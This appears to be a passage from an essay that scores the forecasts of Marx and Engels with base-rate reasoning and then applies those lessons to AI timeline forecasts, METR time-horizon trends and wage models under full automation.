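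His model of success was Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. (Lakatos says that Halley calculated the return to the minute. Halley in fact expected it around the end of 1758, and a German farmer spotted it that Christmas, which is impressive enough.)

Lakatos contrasted this with four predictions he attributed to Marxism: that workers would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. All four failed. Marxists then used imperialism to explain rising wages, and found explanations for the uprisings in Berlin in 1953, Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968 and for the quarrel between Russia and China. Lakatos complained that they had "cooked up" these explanations after the event.

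The charge is partly unfair. The last two predictions belong more to later communist governments than to Marx, and Marx and Engels had looked to Russia for a revolution decades before 1917. *background actually marxists were better* (2026), a blogger's reply to Lakatos, argues that the failure of working-class unity across borders in the First World War is a much better example of a refuted prediction than the revolution in Russia. That seems right about the Manifesto and the International, though Engels had privately feared this failure. Lakatos's point about imperialism is stronger, because British real wages had been rising for some seventy years when Lenin published his theory in 1917 that colonial profits bribed the better-paid workers.

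In *Marxism as Science* (1990), the sociologist Michael Burawoy accepted Lakatos's test but reached the opposite conclusion. He treated the theory of history in the 1859 preface as Marxism's hard core and argued that Marxism had progressed by explaining anomalies. German Marxists had to explain why capitalism survived, Russian Marxists why revolution could come in a backward country, and western Marxists such as Gramsci why workers in rich countries had not followed Russia's example. In his account, each generation kept the core, explained something its predecessors could not, and made new predictions, some of which came true. The exception was Soviet Marxism, which he thought had degenerated because it stopped responding to history.

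Burawoy and Lakatos largely describe the same events, but they disagree about whether revisions to the theory were growth or excuses. A revision counts as growth if it made a risky new prediction that held up. Trotsky's did, since events in 1917 bore out his argument that workers could take power first in a backward country. He also argued that they could not keep power without support from workers' governments in Europe. The Bolsheviks kept power for over seventy years, but whether the workers themselves held it during that time is open to dispute.

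Engels predicted a permanent depression, and Luxemburg predicted that capitalism would run out of buyers. Events could also have proved these predictions wrong, and they did. One good prediction in several attempts is more than Lakatos allowed with his "Never!", but it is a thin record for a theory whose supporters compared it with physics and with Darwin's work.

### Cohen changes his mind

G.A. Cohen, who wrote the influential defence of Marx's theory of history, later came to think that its forecasts had failed in a way no adjustment could fix. He gave his reasons in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). Classical Marxists, he wrote, had believed that two trends together made equality inevitable, so they spent little time arguing that it was right.

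One predicted trend was the rise of an organised working class, which would grow until it was strong enough to abolish an unequal society. Cohen thought that this class grew for a while, then shrank and divided as production became more sophisticated. Marxists had counted on workers being the majority of society, producing its wealth, being exploited and being in need, all at the same time. Manchester mill hands in 1845 arguably fit all four descriptions. Today the neediest people often have no jobs, and many of the people who produce wealth are not especially needy, so no single group has both the reason and the power to make a revolution.

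The other trend was the growth of productive forces, which would bring such abundance that everyone could have what they needed without leaving anyone else with less. Cohen believed that the limits of the natural environment ruled this out. If there will never be enough to give everyone all they want, people need principles for sharing what there is, and socialists have to defend equality by moral argument after all.

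Cohen's claim about the working class is well supported. Erik Olin Wright, another sympathetic critic, also found that class structures had become more complex, whereas Marx expected a more uniform working class. Cohen's claim about abundance is less secure because it depends on a forecast. Output per head has kept rising, and cheaper clean energy may ease some of the limits he had in mind. But his point does not depend on permanent scarcity, since Marxists could not show that abundance was certain either.

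### Five shared errors

The forecasts differ a good deal, but five errors of judgement recur in them. None depends on the labour theory of value or on Hegel's philosophy.

Marx and Engels projected the recent past forward. British wages had lagged behind output, and they took this to be inherent in capitalism at about the time the lag was ending.

Marx and Engels also treated opposing forces as minor, or assumed they would stay fixed while their own side grew. Engels projected the SPD's vote without considering how its divided opponents would respond as it approached power. Those opponents made electoral pacts against it. Self-defeating forecasts are an extreme case of this error.

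A third error was to treat the outcome of several uncertain steps as certain. Engels's account of how capitalism ends has five steps, each of which looks likely once the one before has happened. If each has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

| Step | Chance of getting this far, % | What happened in the rich industrial countries |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gathers in large firms | 70 | Yes |
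| Most people come to work for wages | 49 | Yes |
| Workers unite behind a socialist party | 34 | Partly |
| The party wins power | 24 | In some countries, for a time |
| It makes the means of production public property | 17 | No |

Engels would have needed to be about 99% sure of each step in the chain to be 95% sure of the last one. He and Marx were right about the early steps, and a supporter in 1912 could see most of the chain coming true, but the conclusion was wrong.

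Multiplying the probabilities can also make the prediction look less likely than it is. If success at the first step raises the chance of each later step to, say, 90%, the total is 46%. Marxists could also fairly reply that capitalism might fall through war or stagnation even if one of these steps failed. With two independent routes at 17% each, the chance that at least one works is about 31%. These corrections raise the estimate well above 17% but leave it far from certain.

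Engels's forecast of a world war contains the clearest case of inferring the outcome of a crisis from the crisis itself. He was right about much of the destruction, but he treated a workers' victory as its certain result. Evidence that the old order was in danger was only weak evidence for what would replace it, and after 1918 it gave way to communism in one country and to parliaments or right-wing dictatorships in others.

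The last error was to move the predicted date while keeping the theory. In 1850 Marx and Engels wrote that revolution was as sure as the next crisis. Suppose a follower was 90% confident in this rule and took it to mean that each crisis had a 90% chance of bringing revolution, compared with 10% if the rule was false. After the crisis of 1857 passed without a revolution, the follower's confidence should have dropped to 50%. It should have fallen to 10% after 1866 and to about 1% after 1873. Engels still quoted the rule with approval in 1895.

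Moving a predicted date is sometimes reasonable. If Marx and Engels had given each crisis a 20% chance of bringing revolution, the chance of three in a row passing without one would have been 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and they could justifiably have waited for a fourth. Their mistake was to claim near certainty each time and then treat each failure as a matter of timing.

### Dated and undated claims

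No forecast shows all five errors. The rate of profit in Britain had recently been rising, so the prediction that it would fall did not extend the trend there. Engels's electoral forecast made little use of Marx's economics. The expectation that revolution would go fastest in England came from the theory and ran against the trend there after 1848. So neither extrapolation nor bad theory explains the whole record.

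The forecasts differ most in whether anyone could have found out that they were wrong.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event with a date | SPD in power by about 1900 | The date passes | Wrong |
| Direction without a date | Large firms gain ground | A long movement the other way | Right |
| Condition and result | A Russian revolution and a western one together let the commune lead to communism | Both revolutions happen and the commune fails | Untested |
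| Tendency | The rate of profit falls as capital outgrows labour | Long falls have some other cause | Partly right |
| Event without a date | The expropriation of the expropriators | Nothing in particular | Too vague to score |

The dated forecasts of events have the worst record, but Marx and Engels learned the most from them. Engels lengthened the trade cycle from five years to ten after his date for the second crisis had passed, and the failures of 1848 and 1857 led Marx to expect slower change. Chapter 32 of *Capital* gave no date, so no missed deadline could force a similar revision, which is partly why it kept its authority for generations.

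Even an undated forecast can become less credible over time if its supporters say how likely they think it is. Someone who gave capitalism an even chance of ending in each half-century after 1867 would have put the chance of its surviving to 2026 at about 11%. Its survival should lower confidence in the original odds, though it isn't a refutation. Marx never gave odds, so readers have to supply their own.

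## What the record says about AI forecasts

Many people now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring a transition as complete as the one Marx and Engels predicted. In the boldest forecasts, AI systems take over AI research, use it to improve themselves, and become better than people at almost all work. That would end an economy in which most people live by selling their labour. Sceptics reply that intelligent people have often believed on theoretical grounds that a final transition was near, and have been wrong, so the base rate justifies giving a new forecast of this kind a low starting probability.

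Marx and Engels's record is a fair reason for caution in predicting how an AI transition would end, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, which is the opposite of Marx and Engels's mistake.

### The comparison with prophecy

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares warnings about AI with religious prophecy. It starts from a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions of the end of the world and finds a common pattern in such stories: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a perfect society. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the time of troubles. The threat is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with goals people do not share. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

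Marx's theory fits the pattern about as well, with trade crises as the troubles and a classless society at the end. In the 1859 preface he wrote that capitalism closes the "prehistory of human society". But a story's shape is weak evidence about whether it is true. Warnings of nuclear war in the 1950s had much the same shape, and they concerned weapons that existed. The resemblance may explain why people find a forecast attractive, which is a reason to check its evidence more carefully, but Thelot does not check it. A list of predicted apocalypses also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

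### Counting the failures

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a run of failures into a probability. Suppose that all forecasts of some kind have the same unknown chance *p* of coming true, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. After *n* failures and no successes, the estimated chance that the next forecast comes true is:

∫ p(1−p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1−p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n+2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

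Marx, Engels and Bebel made at least seven separate forecasts of revolution, socialist power or collapse that failed. They expected revolution after a crisis in 1852 or 1853, after a crash in 1852, and after the crash of 1857. Later they expected capitalism to give way under permanent depression, workers to win by the end of a world war, the SPD to take power by about 1900, and most delegates at Erfurt to live to see socialism. With seven failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next theory of a final transition a one in nine chance. If Marxism counts as one failed forecast, the chance is one in three.

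Seven is too many independent cases, because a few people who shared a theory and read each other's letters made all the forecasts. If the theory was wrong about how capitalism ends, the forecasts were likely to fail together. We can learn a lot about that theory from seven failures, but hardly more about other theories than from one. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing the number of cases, *n*, by 1 + (n−1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, seven forecasts count as 1.75, and the rule gives 27%.

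The rule also starts from the generous assumption that a forecast has an even chance of coming true when there is no record to judge it by. The figure of one in three comes more from that assumption than from anything Marx did.

The choice of comparison class matters even more. When a class includes *s* successes among *n* cases, the rule becomes (s+1)/(n+2).

| Comparison class | Right | Wrong | Chance for the next case |
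|---|---|---|---|
| Marxism as a single forecast | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Seven Marxist forecasts | 0 | 7 | 11% |
| Dated predictions of the apocalypse | 0 | about 200 | 0.5% |
| Years of AI research since 1956 without a full transition | 0 | 70 | 1.4% for the next year, 12% for the next ten |
| Marx and Engels's forecasts of trends, leaving out the partly right ones | 4 | 2 | 63% |

The four successes in the last row are the predictions that large firms, wage labour and the world market would grow and that crises would recur. The two failures are the predictions that real wages would fall and that machinery would make skill worthless. Each row is a defensible way to describe the past, and they give answers from under 1% to over 60%. Another possible reference class is cases where theory pointed to a drastic change and the change came. For example, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, worked out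 the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the United States used atomic bombs 12 years later.

Tom Davidson tried to do this more carefully in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), treating years of AI research and growth in computing power as trials. His central estimate was about an 8% chance that by 2036 AI would be able to do any mental work a human can. He deliberately ignored everything known about how capable AI systems already were, because a starting estimate is meant to come before that evidence.

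Evidence can then change the starting probability a great deal. Suppose the current evidence is ten times as likely if an AI transition is near as if it is not. A starting probability of 33% then rises to 83%, 11% rises to 56%, and 0.5% rises to only about 5%. Two people who agree about the evidence on AI may therefore disagree about the forecast because one compares it with Marx's predictions and the other with those of doomsday cults.

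### The hinge of history

Philosophers have debated a more abstract version of the base-rate argument. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that people now live during "the hinge of history", a few centuries that will decide whether humanity survives to spread through the galaxy. William MacAskill thinks this is probably false, though he wrote in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) that many people he knew who cared about the very long-run future would give this century a more than 30% chance of being the most influential ever.

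MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, defined a time's influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then rather than investing them for later. He took the claim that we live at the hinge of history to mean that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He argued that, without other evidence, people should reason as if they were a random sample of everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

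Raising the probability of a claim from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill notes that a good medical trial that just reaches statistical significance supplies a factor of about three, and that the arguments about superintelligence are informal. He compares them to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order, where the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled the pack. Similarly, people who conclude by careful reasoning that they live at the most important moment ever have probably made a mistake. His historical example is Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages", but the Second International would be an equally good example.

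Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that the probability is tiny because the claim assumes a vast future. Parfit considered this time decisive because humanity might not survive it. On MacAskill's definition, anyone who knew they lived at the hinge would know that humanity was safe, and would have no reason to hurry to prevent its extinction.

Mogensen's main point is mathematical. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions. If *N* is uncertain, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N*, which may be far larger than 1 divided by the average of *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, to that average. This is small, but more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

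MacAskill also argued from past trends. An educated European in 1600 knew so little science, and held such mistaken moral beliefs, that he would have done more good by passing his money on to the present than by spending it. If knowledge keeps growing, people today should likewise pass resources on. Mogensen objected that the argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investing but seems to count changing a society's values as spending, although both have their effect through what later people do.

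Mogensen's reply to the first argument seems right, and there is a simpler reason the argument has limited force against AI forecasts. AI could take over most work by 2040 without 2040 being the most influential time in history. Similarly, someone in 1780 could have predicted that industrialisation would transform nearly every society without believing in a hinge of history. MacAskill's argument applies to the stronger view, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the first superintelligence will settle the entire future. He concedes that there are strong arguments that this century is unusually influential.

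### How AI forecasts have done

Like Engels, some early AI researchers expected change too soon. Herbert Simon, an American economist and a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Some famous recent predictions have also been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent forecasts whose dates have passed and marks four as misses, including the forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was the forecast of a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so this is not a representative sample.

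Broader records from the past two years show the opposite. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

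Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress. In a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, with a computer-checked proof. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have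 large effects on output or employment.

Similar surprises came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a system's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described a forecast from January 2026 that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

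The best-known forecast of a rapid transition is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year but thought a later date more likely than not. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The scenario was too fast, as Marx and Engels's predictions were, but by much less, since its three years of progress would take four at 75% of the pace.

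The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since brought its forecasts forward. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed its development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most optimistic of them had given only a 50% chance of reaching the first of these milestones before 2029.

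Marx and Engels postponed their dates because the revolution had not come, whereas AI forecasters have recently been moving theirs earlier because results came sooner than expected. That is a difference in the evidence, but Marx and Engels also had successes of this kind before they were proved wrong about revolution. The crash of 1857 came when they expected it, and the socialist vote nearly doubled in 1890. So far, AI forecasters have been surprised mostly by things they can measure, and their predictions of the transition itself have not yet been tested.

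### Which AI claims are trends

The growth of time horizons is a trend in Popper's sense, and the measurements have held up well under criticism. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long humans take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only about four months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

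Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to show that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, the relation between human time and difficulty for AI is close to regular, so the irregularity affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

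It is less clear how far the trend extends beyond METR's tasks, most of which have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that depend on judgement. When AI systems designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

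Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is much wider in ordinary work. He compared an estimate based on METR's chart, 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that their systems reliably completed research tasks of only about 9 to 12 minutes. Critics have replied that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. If real-world horizons are growing as fast as METR's, a 133-fold gap amounts to seven doublings, or a delay of about two years. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's between June and October. If that continues, the trend on checkable tasks is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do most jobs.

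Forecasters also have to decide what the trend implies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, as he then estimated, this change brings the forecast date forward by about six months without any new measurement of the trend. He may be right, but Engels made the same kind of judgement when he decided that 2.5 million votes would make a government capitulate.

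A further claim is that AI is speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. This estimate shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than anything else did. It is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

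| Claim | Kind of claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes ever longer checkable tasks | Measured trend | Well established |
| AI can solve famous open problems in mathematics | Event | Has happened |
| The trend extends to messy work and to judgement | Inference from the trend | Disputed |
| AI is speeding up AI research | Estimate, partly from secret evidence | Probably true, but the size is uncertain |
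| AI will replace the best AI researchers in 2027 | Dated conclusion | Unresolved |
| AI will then soon surpass experts at nearly everything | Conditional conclusion | Unresolved |
| The result will be abundance, or human extinction | Conclusion about the outcome | Unresolved |

Marx and Engels's record is most relevant to the lower rows. They were right about several processes but wrong about where these would lead, so a steep line on METR's chart does not justify near-certainty about what happens after it. AI forecasters have avoided some of Marx and Engels's mistakes by publishing dates and probabilities and grading their own work. They can also already observe a small version of the step they care about most, whereas nobody in 1850 could measure how far workers had begun to take over the economy.

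Trends also run into limits, as the German socialist vote did when the party ran short of industrial workers to win over. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, though automated research may make up for this. Their group also argues for a pause in AI development. If governments agreed to a pause because of the forecast, the forecast would be self-defeating, and events in 2027 would not test it.

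### Wages under full automation

Some economists have revived the forecast of falling wages, but only if machines become able to do everything workers do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide work into tasks of varying complexity and let machines take over ever harder ones. Wages then depend on how fast automation advances relative to the growth of capital, much as in Marx's account of the reserve army. While some tasks still need people, more capital can make their work more valuable. Once machines can do every task, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, so if it does an hour's work for £2, the hourly wage cannot stay above £2. This collapse assumes that human tasks can only get so complex. If there are always harder ones, wages may rise forever. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) also expects wages to settle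 at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, but that cost could be high, so labour's share of income could fall towards zero without workers becoming poorer. *Robot Arithmetic* (2019), by Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning, is more optimistic. It shows that new technology raises average wages if it makes capital goods cheaper relative to consumer goods and labour is the only thing in fixed supply. Scarce land or energy could overturn this result. Machines cannot yet do everything workers do, so the forecast remains untested.

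In Marx's own theory, only labour creates surplus value. As Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* explains, an economy with almost no workers would therefore produce almost none, however hard employers exploited the few who remained. The rate of profit would fall to nearly zero, and capitalists would stop investing. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, the owners of machines end up with nearly all the income. The forecasts differ because Marx's relies on the labour theory of value, which most economists reject. If they are right, an automated factory can still make a profit by selling its goods for more than it spends on machines, energy and materials.
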